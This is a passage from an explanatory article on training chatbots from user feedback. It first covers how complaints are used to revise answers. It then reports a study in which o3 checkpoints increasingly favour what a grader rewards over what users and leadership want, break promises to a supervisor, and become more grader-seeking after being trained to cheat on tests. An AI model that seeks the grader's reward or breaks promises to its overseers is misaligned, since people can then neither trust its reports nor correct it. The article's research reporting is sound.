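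If the judges in Liu and colleagues' tests had the same weakness, the results may understate the value of complaints. But the figures from real conversations are uncertain too. A revision counted as "fixing the problem" if it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. Another model judged whether each revision succeeded, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is firmer for answers in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted an error, so the right correction was known. On these answers, simulated feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

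Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to remove complaints that applied only to the person who made them. For example, a user may ask for a pasta recipe and then say that it should be vegan. The first answer wasn't wrong, and the complaint isn't a reason to train the model to give everyone vegan recipes. Their software classified only 48% of complaints as ones that should affect answers to other users. The same message can be a correction, a new request or a fact about one person, and a single score for the previous answer doesn't show which.

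Some newer methods use the message itself. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes its training signal from the user's next message. In its examples, an unrelated message, such as a sum after a request for an email, produces almost no change. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines users' messages with their longer conversation histories and reports better personalised answers than strong alternatives. But it used a fixed set of past conversations. In a live system, the model's new behaviour would change what users write next, as Cobot's statistics changed life in LambdaMOO.

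### Learning the intent or the score

A chatbot can learn to say "bye" too often because this raises its score, without having any concept of a score. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

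They separated the two by changing what models believed. They took saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and made two copies of each. One copy trained on thousands of invented documents that described an automatic grader as preferring single quotation marks in computer code and users as preferring double ones. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The measure was

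$$\text{gap} = P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader prefers single}) - P(\text{single} \mid \text{grader prefers double})$$

where users always prefer the opposite of what the grader prefers. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If the documents had described only the grader, a model might have used single quotation marks because it assumed that users wanted them too.

Later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader over both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others.

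In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
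|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This training run focused on capabilities and was not driven by user feedback. The checkpoints had also received no safety training, so the results don't show what thumbs-up ratings do to a model or how the released o3 behaved. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes was responsible, but the checkpoints all come from a single run, with no parallel run to isolate the effect of any one part of the training. They have somewhat stronger evidence from a comparison with an untreated model. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one feature of coding style.

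The results matter for human trainers because a person who rates answers is also a grader. When a user approves of an honest answer, that rewards both a model that values honesty and a model that has learned that this user likes honesty. More ratings of the same kind won't show which model is being trained, and neither will a more expert rater, unless she can create a situation in which honesty and approval conflict.
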